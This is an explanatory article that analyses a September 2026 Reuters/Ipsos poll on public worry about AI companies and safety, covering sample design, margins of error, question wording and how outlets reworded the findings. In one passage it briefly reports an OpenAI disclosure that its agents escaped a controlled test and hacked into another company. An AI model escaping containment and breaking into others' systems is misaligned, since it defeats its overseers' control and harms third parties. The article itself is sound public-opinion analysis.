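# The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 on AI companies and safety: what it found and how far it can be relied on

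## What the poll found and who ran it

The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 is a national survey of US adults that included questions about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that develop it. In its best-known result, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. "AI companies" here means the firms that build leading AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google. The poll also found that 55% thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

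The poll was run by Ipsos, a market research company, in partnership with Reuters, a news agency. In the methodology note to its *Core Political Presidential Approval Tracker* (2026), a set of slides from May, Ipsos describes a poll in the same series as conducted "by Ipsos in partnership with Reuters". Ipsos does the interviewing and Reuters reports the results, so Reuters was a partner in the survey and also chose which of the AI answers to print.

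Ipsos conducted the poll online from Thursday 17 to Sunday 20 September 2026, interviewing 1,277 adults across the country. The margin of error, which allows for chance in who was sampled, was 3 percentage points in either direction. Reuters published the AI results on Tuesday 22 September, in an article by reporter Jason Lange.

### The published results

The table lists every AI result that Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The last column gives the share of respondents with no opinion. For two questions, Lange wrote that the respondents who gave neither main answer "weren't sure or didn't answer", so their share is 100% minus the shares for the two main answers. For the other questions, he did not describe the remaining respondents.

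| Subject | Answers | No opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they have not | Not published (27% did not express this worry) |
| What is more important for the US | 73% ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly; 23% staying ahead of the rest of the world | Not published (4% chose neither) |
| Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing; 13% a bad thing | 32% |
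| AI's effect on society | 39% negative; 11% positive | 50% |
| News that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, more oversight and safety standards | 69% had followed it | Not published (31% did not report following it) |
| Federal officials' role in setting safety standards | "Most" wanted a major role; no percentage | Not published |
| AI companies' ability to regulate themselves | "Many" lacked confidence in it; no percentage | Not published |

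Two different results in the table are both 73%. One is the share of respondents who worried about what AI companies had failed to do, and the other is the share who, given two national priorities, put safe and responsible development above staying ahead of other countries. A person could hold either view without the other. For example, someone might think the companies are careful enough and still rank safety first.

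Reuters did not publish the number of people who gave both answers, but the minimum can be calculated. About 27% of respondents did not express the worry about companies. Even if all of them chose safe development as the priority, 73 − 27 = 46% of the sample must have given both answers. The overlap is therefore between 46% and 73%, give or take about a point for rounding. A writer who says that "73% want safety first because they distrust the companies" assumes both that the overlap is at the top of that range and that distrust is the reason people want safety first.

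Since 73% of respondents worried about the companies and only 55% called a slowdown a good thing, the same kind of subtraction shows that at least 18% worried without endorsing a slowdown. Only 39% saw a negative effect on society, so at least 34% worried about the companies without calling AI's present effect negative. That position is coherent because the question about companies concerned the prevention of serious harm, and a person can want better precautions against something that has not yet happened.

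Half of the respondents took no side on whether AI's effect was negative or positive, and nearly a third took none on a slowdown. Among those who did take a side, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by about three and a half to one, and supporters of a slowdown outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. On these figures, it would be false to say that most Americans think AI is harming society. The claim that most Americans want a slowdown rests on the 55% who called it a good thing, which is milder than demanding one.

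Supporters of faster development can fairly point to the 45% who did not call a slowdown good. In the article, Lange summarized their argument that AI could raise productivity, speed up scientific discovery and transform industries from healthcare to finance. President Donald Trump also backs fast development. But supporters cannot count the undecided as allies, since only 13% of respondents called a slowdown bad and only 23% put staying ahead first.

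Some of the news behind the answers involved AI agents, which are AI models set to carry out tasks on computers by themselves, over many steps. An ordinary chatbot only answers on the screen, while an agent may also run programs, open files or send messages. Lange mentioned a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival, and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. None of the published results measures opinion about agents specifically.

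### Toplines and bases

Pollsters usually support a news report like this with a topline, a document that gives each question's exact wording, the answers in percent, the dates and the sample size. Ipsos regularly publishes toplines for its surveys with Reuters. The July topline, Ipsos (2026), covers 1,248 interviews, and the August one, Ipsos (2026), covers 1,215.

The August document, for example, gives the interview dates, 21 to 24 August, on its first page, along with the source of the respondents, a standing panel called KnowledgePanel. It also gives a separate margin of error for each main group: 2.9 points for all respondents, but 5.6 for Republicans, of whom there were only 324. The questions follow in full, each with its own table. In one, 16% said the country was heading in the right direction, 69% said it was on the wrong track, 14% said they did not know and 1% skipped the question.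 Columns beside the total show that 40% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats chose "wrong track".

That level of detail would help with the September results. Lange combined people who were unsure with people who did not answer, whereas a topline reports them separately. This matters for the 50% with no opinion on AI's effect, because people who skip a question may not have considered it, unlike those who pick "don't know". In August, between 1% and 3% of respondents skipped the questions about the country's direction and Trump's record. If September was similar, nearly all of that 50% said they were unsure, but only the September topline could confirm this.

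A topline also gives the base of each percentage, which is the group it refers to. The base can be all adults, registered voters only, or a narrower group such as people who use AI at work. The choice of base can change the result. In the August survey, Trump's approval was 33% among all adults and 37% among registered voters. Support for the Democratic candidate for Congress was 35% among all adults and 41% among registered voters, largely because 16% of all adults did not plan to vote, compared with 5% of registered voters. But 69% of both groups said the country was on the "wrong track."

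The September results are for US adults, and a reader should check that a later survey covers the same group before comparing the two. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), for example, covered an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. That figure excludes adults who are not registered to vote. Comparing it with the September figure of 73% would suggest an 11-point rise in concern, but the two figures come from different questions and different groups.

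Writers can also change a percentage's base after the fact by dropping the undecided. In September, 55% of all respondents called a slowdown a good thing, which becomes 81% when only the 68% who gave a view are counted. The 81% applies only to people with a view, not to Americans as a whole.

### What Ipsos and Reuters made public

As of 23 October, Ipsos' running list of its surveys, *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026), had an entry for a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September. The entry covered only Republicans' falling approval of Trump and the cost of living, and Ipsos listed no separate release for the AI questions. The public record of the AI results is the Reuters report.

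A second Reuters article, *Trump approval falls to record low of 32% as high costs bite* (Lange, 2026), reported on 21 September on a four-day poll that had closed on the same Sunday as the AI poll. The matching dates suggest that Ipsos put the AI questions into a general political survey, alongside questions on Trump and household costs, and that Reuters drew two stories from it. If so, respondents had other subjects on their minds as they answered, though the order of the questions is unknown.

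The AI poll is easier to identify by its dates than by its name, because the list has an entry titled "Reuters/Ipsos September 2026 Survey" that is for a different poll. That earlier poll, conducted from 11 to 14 September, covered Trump's presidency, the midterm elections and construction projects in Washington.

The September topline is missing, and Reuters gave no breakdown of the AI answers by party or age. Party figures probably exist, since Lange reported Republicans' approval of Trump from what appears to be the same survey. Age figures are less certain. The August topline has columns for all respondents, registered voters, Republicans, Democrats and independents, but none for age groups, so a September topline in the same format would show the AI answers by party but not by age. Until Ipsos or Reuters releases more, claims that the 73% was "bipartisan", or that the young or the old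 drove it, have no support in this poll.

The largest gap is the missing percentage for those who favored a major role for federal officials in setting safety standards. "Most" could mean 51% or 85%, which would describe quite different political situations. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the nearest published figures in the series, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025: 68% thought the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% to ensure economic stability. Those results make a majority in September 2026 unsurprising, but they don't show how large it was, because regulation by "the government" is a broader idea than a major role for federal officials in setting safety standards, and a year of AI news lay between the two surveys.

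Because so little has been published, small changes in retelling matter. Lange wrote that people "worry" that companies have not gone far enough, which they can do without believing it. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), an edited version of the story on the news site bdnews24, uses "believe" instead, and the opening of International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) uses "saying". The original Reuters headline had already gone further, replacing "worry" with "say" and "serious harm" with "disaster".

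The bdnews24 version also swapped "many" and "most". In Lange's article, "many" lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves and "most" wanted a major federal role. In the edited text, "most" had limited confidence and "many" wanted the federal role. Neither result has a published percentage, so these words are the only evidence of its size. Lange's original wording is the one to cite, because a reader who saw only the edited version would think the wrong finding had majority support.

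A percentage quoted without its question can also mislead, because the same figures appeared in other results that month. Besides the two AI results, 73% was Trump's approval among Republicans in Lange's article of 21 September. It was also the share of people concerned about a potential threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out on 30 September. Similarly, 69% had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, and a different Ipsos survey that month found 69% concerned about the construction of AI data centers.

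Before relying on the poll to judge what Washington should do about AI, a careful reader checks who the 1,277 respondents were, how precise the percentages are, what the questions asked, and what people had been hearing when they answered. The reader also checks whether opinion had changed since earlier surveys and whether other pollsters got similar answers.

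## Checking who was asked and how precise the figures are

Whether 1,277 people can represent all US adults depends mainly on how Ipsos found them. Lange reported only that the poll took place online, which could mean either of two very different methods. Some pollsters interview a probability-based panel, a standing group of people recruited at random, usually by home address. Others use opt-in panels, whose members signed up on their own initiative, often for small rewards.

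The September poll very probably used a probability-based panel. Ipsos named its own such panel, KnowledgePanel, as the source of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos toplines for May (Ipsos (2026)), June (Ipsos), July (Ipsos (2026)) and August (Ipsos), and September's sample was about the same size as those four. Ipsos also used it for two much larger Reuters polls, one of 4,531 adults in early June (Ipsos (2026)) and one of 4,505 that ended on 3 August (Ipsos (2026)). Its use in September is an inference, because Lange did not name the panel and the September topline is missing.

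### How Ipsos makes a KnowledgePanel poll

Ipsos recruits from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses. It sorts the addresses into groups using data about each one, then draws at random within each group, according to its methodology statement (Ipsos, 2026). It draws extra addresses from the households that are hardest to recruit or keep, such as Hispanic households and those with young adults, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Representativeness 2025*. Ipsos recruited by dialing random telephone numbers until 2009, then switched to addresses as more homes gave up their landlines, according to a Pew Research Center (2025) methodology.

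Each selected household gets a letter inviting its adults to join, along with a brochure, an acceptance form, a prepaid envelope and $2 in cash (Ipsos, 2021). Households that don't reply get reminders and, if Ipsos can match a phone number to the address, a call. People can accept by mail, by phone or online (Ipsos, 2023). If a home has no internet access, Ipsos provides a tablet and pays for a data plan, so the panel includes people who were offline when they joined.

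Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports an average of 61,073 active panel members a month, so the September respondents would be about 2% of the panel. For a national poll, Ipsos uses its patented method to draw a sample of members. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sampling and Weighting Methodology*, the panel resembles the adult population fairly closely before any correction, except for groups whose members drop out more often.

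The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less so that the sample matches the population. For example, if adults under 30 were 20% of the population but 16% of respondents, each of those respondents would count as 20/16 = 1.25 people. In the May, June and July polls, Ipsos weighted by age and gender, race and ethnicity, education, income, region and whether people lived in a metropolitan area, using population figures from a Census Bureau survey. It also weighted by party identification and by how people voted in 2024, if they voted.

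The two political weights correct for a sample with too many Democrats or Republicans, but they matter less for AI than for most political questions. In July, 38% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans saw AI's effect on society as negative. If Democrats had wrongly replaced Republicans in 5% of the sample, the overall figure would have moved by half a point (5% of the 10-point gap). The same mistake would have moved Trump's August approval by nearly 4 points, since 82% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved.

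### How opt-in panels differ

Many AI polls use opt-in panels instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days in June, using panels from a marketplace called Cint Exchange. It then weighted the answers by demographics and 2024 vote, much as Ipsos does.

Weighting cannot fully replace random selection. It can correct the share of young women in a sample, but not any difference between young women who join survey sites and those who don't. Random selection also lets the pollster know each household's chance of being invited and calculate a response rate, neither of which is possible with an opt-in sample.

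In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center compared three probability-based and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks, which are figures already known from reliable sources such as government surveys. The probability-based samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

Some of the extra error comes from people who answer carelessly or make things up to collect a reward. In a 2022 opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pollsters try to catch such respondents with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully will get right. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed them. These checks are less useful now that AI can fill in surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an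 AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, as he reports in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025).

Fraudsters would find it harder to join KnowledgePanel repeatedly, because each household needs an invitation sent to its address. Members can still answer carelessly, but if the September poll used this panel, bogus answers are unlikely to explain a result as large as 73%.

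### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample differs a little from the population by chance. The margin of error gives the likely size of that difference, normally at 95% confidence: if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the formula is

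margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The 1.96 widens it to cover 95% of samples. The size of the country does not appear in the formula, because a random sample of 1,277 is about as precise for 270 million adults as for one million.

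For a sample of 1,277 people and a result of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,277) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. Pollsters usually publish this margin for the whole survey because the margin is largest at 50%. For a result of 73%, it falls to 2.4 points.

Weighting makes the real margin of error larger because the result depends more heavily on the answers of the people who count for more. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase an estimate's variance compared with a simple random sample. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the margin grows by the square root of the design effect.

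A reader can calculate the design effect from a published margin. In August, Ipsos interviewed 1,215 people and gave a margin of 2.9 points. The formula alone gives 2.81, so the design effect was (2.9/2.81)², or about 1.06. Because Ipsos rounds the margin, the true value could be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.10. Ipsos itself reported design effects of 1.07 in May, 1.04 in June and 1.06 in July. With a design effect of 1.06, September's margin would be 2.8 points, which fits the rounded figure of 3 that Lange reported.

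Other pollsters' surveys have much higher design effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults on another probability-based panel, had a design effect of 1.68. The same calculation also gives high design effects for two September polls, one by The Economist/YouGov (2026) and one by the AP-NORC Center (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

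| Survey | People interviewed | Margin from the formula alone | Published margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, August | 1,215 adults | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.06 (calculated) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 adults | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.68 (published) |
| The Economist/YouGov, September | 1,461 registered voters | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 (calculated) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.8–1.9 (calculated) |
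| AP-NORC Center, September | 2,140 adults | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 (calculated) |

With Annenberg's design effect of 1.68, the September poll's margin of error would be 2.74 × √1.68 = 3.6 points. Its 1,277 interviews would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 760, compared with about 1,205 at Ipsos' usual design effect.

The gap between pollsters has at least two possible causes. One is uneven weighting. By a common approximation, the design effect is 1 plus the square of the weights' typical deviation from their average. If half the respondents counted as 0.75 of a person and half as 1.25, the typical deviation would be 0.25 and the design effect would be 1 + 0.25², or about 1.06. A design effect of 1.68 requires a typical deviation of 0.82. KnowledgePanel is large and already resembles the population, so Ipsos can draw a balanced sample that needs only light weighting.

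The other is the method of calculation. Annenberg estimated the variance by comparing results from different parts of its sample. Ipsos published its design effects without explaining how it calculated them. In a conference presentation for Ipsos, Coopersmith (2026) described weighting in two stages, first for each person's chance of selection and then for non-response. A design effect that covered only the second stage would be too low. It is therefore safer to treat 2.8 points as the smallest plausible margin for September and to check whether a finding also holds at 3.6.

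### Why party results are less certain

The margin of error grows when a pollster divides the sample into smaller groups. In August it was 5.6 points for Republicans and 5.3 for the slightly larger group of 357 Democrats. A comparison between the parties is even less certain, because both figures can be off. The margin for the difference is √(5.6² + 5.3²) = 7.7 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points between the parties could easily be chance.

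In May, 37% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans answered the monthly question on AI's effect on society by calling the effect negative, a gap of 5 points. By July the gap was 10 points. The margin of error on that 5-point increase is about 10 points, so the two polls do not establish that the gap changed or that AI was becoming a partisan issue.

Larger samples reduce the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many interviews. In the June poll of 4,531 adults, the margins were 2.6 points for Republicans and 2.7 for Democrats. If Reuters or Ipsos releases September's AI results by party, the margins will probably be close to August's.

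### Errors that no margin covers

Besides chance, non-response can cause error. Most people throw away an invitation to join a survey panel, and some members ignore any given survey. The resulting error equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between their views and respondents' views, so a larger sample would not reduce it. If 90% did not respond and they were 10 points less worried about AI companies than respondents of the same age, education and party, the poll would overstate the worry by 9 points.

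In *There's an app for that*, Bertoni (2026) of Ipsos reported that young adults, people with less education and non-White members answer fewer surveys and leave the panel more often. Weighting restores these groups' share of the sample, but it relies on those who do answer to represent those who don't. Coopersmith, also of Ipsos, noted an industry-wide concern that political attitudes affect who joins panels and who responds.

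Attitudes to technology are a particular worry in a poll about AI. People who agree to take regular online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, and Ipsos' list of weights includes nothing on internet or AI use. This could make respondents less worried about AI than the public, and the 73% too low. But they may also follow the news more closely and have heard more about AI's dangers, which would push the figure up, so the direction of the error is unknown. The 69% who had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown is probably the result most exposed to this error, since people who regularly answer political surveys are likely to be more interested in the news.

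Ipsos ran the May, June and July polls only in English, although its panel has 3,749 Spanish-language members, about 6% of the total. If it did the same in September, the results also leave out adults who cannot answer a survey in English.

Question wording can also shift answers by more than the margin of error, and the list of possible answers matters too. From May to July, Ipsos offered "mix of positive and negative" as an answer to the question on AI's effect on society, and 53% or 54% chose it each time. Only 2% skipped the question. In September, half of respondents called the effect neither positive nor negative. Given the earlier results, most of them probably had mixed views, although Lange described them as unsure or not answering.

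A poll's total error can be measured only where the true answer is known. Coopersmith cited a 2023 study in which KnowledgePanel results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 points on average. There is no such benchmark for opinions about AI, so the error in those figures could be larger.

### Which September results hold up

The table applies both design effects to the main September results. The last column uses the larger margin and rounds to the nearest whole percent.

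| Result | Share | Margin at a design effect of 1.06 | Margin at 1.68 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI companies have not gone far enough | 73% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 70–76% |
| Put safe and responsible development first | 73% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 70–76% |
| Put staying ahead of other countries first | 23% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 20–26% |
| Had followed the calls for a slowdown | 69% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 66–72% |
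| Slowdown a good thing | 55% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 51–59% |
| Slowdown a bad thing | 13% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 11–15% |
| AI's effect negative | 39% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 36–42% |
| AI's effect positive | 11% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 9–13% |

Sampling error is too small to erase either 73% majority. Other errors would have to add up to 23 points to do so, about seven times KnowledgePanel's average error on the benchmarks. Three leads are also far too large to be due to chance: safe development over staying ahead, "good" over "bad" on a slowdown, and "negative" over "positive" on AI's effect. But the rise in the negative share from 36% in August to 39% in September could be due to chance.

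The claim that most Americans would welcome a slowdown is less secure, though probably true. Subtracting the larger margin of error from the reported 55% leaves 51.5%. If the panel also overstated support by 3.3 points, its average error, the true figure could be 48%.

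## Checking what the questions asked

A representative sample can still produce a misleading percentage if the pollster slanted the question or a reader takes the answers to mean more than they did. Without the September topline, Lange's paraphrase is the only guide to how most questions were worded. The exception is the monthly question on AI's effect on society, which Ipsos printed in full in earlier toplines.

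Paraphrases in this series can be loose. In June, Ipsos asked how concerned people were that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work. Ipsos's topline shows 22% "not very concerned" and 15% "not at all concerned". *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a Reuters article carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, combined the two groups and reported that 37% did not worry about it "at all", although most of them had answered "not very concerned". The September paraphrases could contain similar errors.

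### Whether AI companies have gone far enough

In Lange's paraphrase, 73% "worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough" in guarding society against serious harm from AI. These respondents think the precautions so far may be too weak. They have not called the companies negligent, which would mean the companies failed to take the care a reasonable firm would. Someone could believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have done everything a business can and still worry, because the technology is hard to control or because only a government could do the rest.

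"Serious harm to society" is also much broader than human extinction. Mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks or fraud would qualify. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of respondents believed AI could threaten civilization. None of the published September results measures that belief. Readers may still connect those results with extinction, because Lange described two Anthropic researchers' warnings of extinction in the same article.

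It is also unknown how strongly people worried. Ipsos often asks "How concerned are you, if at all" or how well a statement describes the respondent's views, then adds the stronger and weaker answers together. In June, 38% were "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned about the increased use of AI, for a total of 73%. In May, 62% said a statement that data centers were necessary to stay competitive in AI described their views well, but only 23% chose "extremely well" or "very well", according to Ipsos. If September's 73% was also such a total and split in similar proportions, between 27% and 38% of adults were strongly worried.

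The other 27% were not necessarily satisfied with the companies. In the June question on the increased use of AI, the other 27% were made up of 18% who were not concerned, 7% who were not sure and 2% who skipped the question. If the September answers split similarly, fewer than one in five adults were not worried about the companies' precautions.

If Ipsos presented only the critical view of the companies, the share who agreed with it could have been raised by agreement bias, the tendency to accept a statement whatever its content, out of politeness or to save effort. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured this bias in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In one group, 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another, 57% agreed that social conditions were more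 to blame than individuals. When a third group had to choose between the two statements, 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions.

The one-sided statement therefore gained 14 points in one direction and 3 in the other. Agreement bias could have made a moderate majority look like a large one, but subtracting the full 14 points from September's result would still leave 59% worried about the companies.

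More generally, people who agree with one side of an issue may also agree with the other if asked. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. The two expectations are compatible, so neither figure alone describes opinion well. Similarly, some of the 73% might have credited the companies for their safety work if Ipsos had asked about it.

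### Safety or staying ahead

Lange paraphrases the second 73% result as a choice between ensuring that AI "is developed safely and responsibly" and staying ahead of the rest of the world. The question was almost certainly forced-choice, meaning respondents had to pick one of two opposed statements. Ipsos used that format in June to ask whether the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs. Respondents split 58% to 38%, with no "not sure" option, and the other 4% skipped the question. September's 73% and 23% also leave 4%, which is consistent with the same format.

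A forced choice limits agreement bias, because agreeing with one statement means rejecting the other. It also shows which goal people would put first if the two conflicted, but not how much they care about the other goal or whether they think there is a conflict.

Many Americans appear to want both safety and US leadership in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77% (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline). If those views held in September, when 73% put safety first, then at least 73 + 77 − 100 = 50% of adults put safety first while also caring at least somewhat about leadership, and at least 16% put safety first while considering leadership extremely or very important. These figures are approximate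 because they combine two surveys with different wording, but they rule out reading the 73% as indifference to foreign competition.

The question also had no good answer for people who think American leadership makes AI safer. Some supporters of fast development argue that if the US slows down, less careful developers elsewhere will set the standard. A respondent who believed this could reasonably have picked either statement.

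The wording probably favored safety. Few people would object to developing AI "responsibly", whereas "staying ahead" can sound like a contest for its own sake. The wording of a 2025 Harris poll, reported by Axios in *Americans to business* (2025), tilted further toward safety. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed even if that meant mistakes. Respondents would find it harder to choose between "preventing accidents" and "preventing China from controlling the most powerful AI", and the 50-point lead for safety might well shrink.

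The order of the two statements is a smaller concern. Pollsters often randomize the order, as Pew Research Center (2026) did with "more excited" and "more concerned" in its June question on AI in daily life. Reuters did not report whether Ipsos did so in September.

### Whether a slowdown would be good

According to Lange, 55% said slowing down AI development would be "a good thing" and 13% "a bad thing". He didn't mention oversight or the companies when describing this question, so the 55% were apparently judging a slowdown alone. In a separate question, he wrote, 69% reported following the companies' calls for a slowdown, more oversight and safety standards.

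Respondents who called a slowdown good did not endorse any particular way of achieving it, such as voluntary action by the companies, a law passed by Congress or a US treaty with China. They also did not accept any particular drawback, such as later medical discoveries or a smaller lead over other countries. Nor did they endorse a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) treated the two separately, reporting that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

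The question about the companies' calls could still have affected the answers if it came first. In May and June, Ipsos asked how much people had heard about debates over data centers immediately before asking whether they supported building them. If Ipsos followed the same pattern in September, everyone, including people who had not heard the news, read that major AI companies wanted a slowdown just before giving an opinion on one.

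Earlier questions can change answers a great deal. *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, 1950) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters from other countries work in the US when that question came first. The figure was 73% among those who had just answered a question about letting American reporters work in Communist countries. Many felt obliged to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. A similar wish for consistency could affect the September poll, because people who have just expressed worry about the companies' precautions may feel they should also favor a slowdown.

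That experiment is an extreme case, because the two questions were mirror images. The AI questions were less closely related, so the effect was probably smaller. But the majority for a slowdown is only five points above half, so even a modest effect could account for the margin.

The companies' calls could also have acted as an endorsement cue, which is information about who supports a proposal. Ariel Edwards-Levy of HuffPost reported a test of such cues in *Republicans Like Obama's Ideas Better When They Think They're Donald Trump's* (2015). Among Republicans, 16% agreed with universal health care when the question attributed the view to Obama, compared with 44% when it attributed the view to Trump. Trump's name reduced agreement among Democrats.

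The effect of a cue from AI companies is harder to predict. Some people would find a slowdown more credible because the firms calling for it stood to lose money. Others distrust the companies and might suspect them of trying to hold back smaller rivals. The cue would probably have less effect than a president's name, but many people have no party position on AI to guide them. Ipsos found in May that 54% of respondents did not know which party had the better approach to AI, compared with 27% for the economy.

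Mentioning oversight could instead lead people who want stricter rules to call a slowdown good because they see the two as linked, even if they don't object to the speed of development. The question about the news combined a slowdown, oversight and safety standards, so its 69% also cannot show how many people knew about the slowdown in particular.

### People with no firm opinion

Some respondents probably had no view on a slowdown until Ipsos asked. People form opinions on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and some will do so even about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop, Robert Oldendick, Alfred Tuchfarber and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion.

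AI is real and constantly in the news, so the problem should be smaller here. Also, 32% gave no view on a slowdown, which suggests that the question left room for uncertainty. Only 4% gave no view when forced to choose between safety and staying ahead, and some of the 73% who gave the majority answer may have had just as little basis for a view. People who form a view during a survey are still answering honestly, but an argument about jobs or China could easily change their answer.

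Dropping the undecided raises support for a slowdown from 55% to 81%. Applying the 81% to all adults means assuming the undecided, if pressed, would split the same way as everyone else.

The undecided might not split the same way as those who gave an opinion. If they split evenly, the result would be 71% to 29% for a slowdown, and if they all opposed it, 55% to 45%. Most of the sample would favor a slowdown in either case, so its supporters don't need the 81% figure to claim a majority.

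### AI's effect on society

An exact wording exists for this question, at least from earlier months. In May, Ipsos asked, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" The answer options were "very positive", "somewhat positive", "mix of positive and negative", "somewhat negative" and "very negative", with no "not sure" option.

If Ipsos kept these answer options in September, most of the half that Lange described as unsure or not answering had chosen the mixed answer. That is probably a considered opinion, since a technology can help doctors and take work from illustrators at the same time. International Business Times repeated Lange's description of these people as unsure.

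The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey shows why the distinction matters. It offered both answers in a question about AI's future impact, and 35% expected equal amounts of good and harm, while only 8% were not sure. The wording of the middle answer matters too. Just 16% chose "neither positive nor negative" in an August 2025 YouGov survey, perhaps because that answer suggests that AI has little effect, whereas "mix" suggests large effects in both directions. That survey also asked about the future, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

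Dropping the middle group is therefore a worse mistake here than on the slowdown question. It would turn 39% negative and 11% positive into 78% and 22% by excluding people who had answered the question.

The negative opinions may be strong. In May, 19% answered "very negative" and 15% "somewhat negative", while only 3% answered "very positive". But the question covers AI's impact "today", so a person who expects great benefits or great dangers later could still answer "mix". The answers also don't show which effects people had in mind, such as lost jobs, cheating in schools or a noisy data center.

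The questions asked before this one may have made people's answers more negative. In May it followed a long series on Trump, the parties, the economy and people's own finances, in which 65% said the country was on the wrong track. Such effects can be large. In December 2008, the Pew Research Center found that 88% of Americans who had just rated President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. The questions on politics might have moved some people from "mix" to "somewhat negative". If Ipsos used the same order each month, though, the effect should be similar every time, so it would distort comparisons between months less than the result for any single month.

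### Federal officials and safety standards

Lange reported that most respondents thought federal officials should play "a major role in setting safety standards". These respondents want the federal government to help decide what counts as safe, but their answer doesn't show whether they want the standards to be binding, who they think should enforce them, or whether they think companies should need permission before releasing a model. Someone who favors voluntary standards and someone who favors strict licensing could both choose "a major role".

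The finding that many lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves also doesn't necessarily mean that they doubted the companies' willingness to do so. A person might trust a company's intentions but doubt that it can hold back while its rivals press ahead. People who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust Washington either. In May, 63% had an unfavorable opinion of the House of Representatives and 63% of the Senate.

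### From the question to the headline

News organizations changed the result about AI companies as they passed it on. The table compares their versions with Lange's opening sentence, which is the available text closest to the question.

| Version | What people did | Who fell short | What they should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange, opening sentence | "worry" | AI companies | "serious harm to society" |
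| Lange, headline | "say" | AI firms | "disaster" |
| Reuters, edited version on bdnews24 | "believe" | AI companies | "serious harm to society" |
| International Business Times, opening sentence | "saying" | AI firms | "serious harm to society" |
| International Business Times, headline | "say" | Tech firms | "harm" |

The headline's word "disaster" goes too far because it suggests a sudden catastrophe, while serious harm can build up slowly, as it would if AI gradually pushed people out of work. The 73% would include respondents who worried only about that kind of harm, but the headline doesn't describe their view. The headline to the 2023 poll had a similar fault, changing "could threaten" civilization to "threatens humanity's future".

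Changing "worry" to "say" or "believe" is a smaller error, and may not be an error. "Say" would be fair if Ipsos asked respondents whether a statement such as "AI companies have not gone far enough" described their views. Without the exact question, "worry" is safer, and International Business Times went back to it in its second sentence.

The *International Business Times* headline also uses the term "tech firms", which includes companies such as phone makers and online shops. As far as Lange's account shows, the question did not cover these. The headline also omits "serious" before "harm", so it understates what people worried about, while the Reuters headline overstates it.

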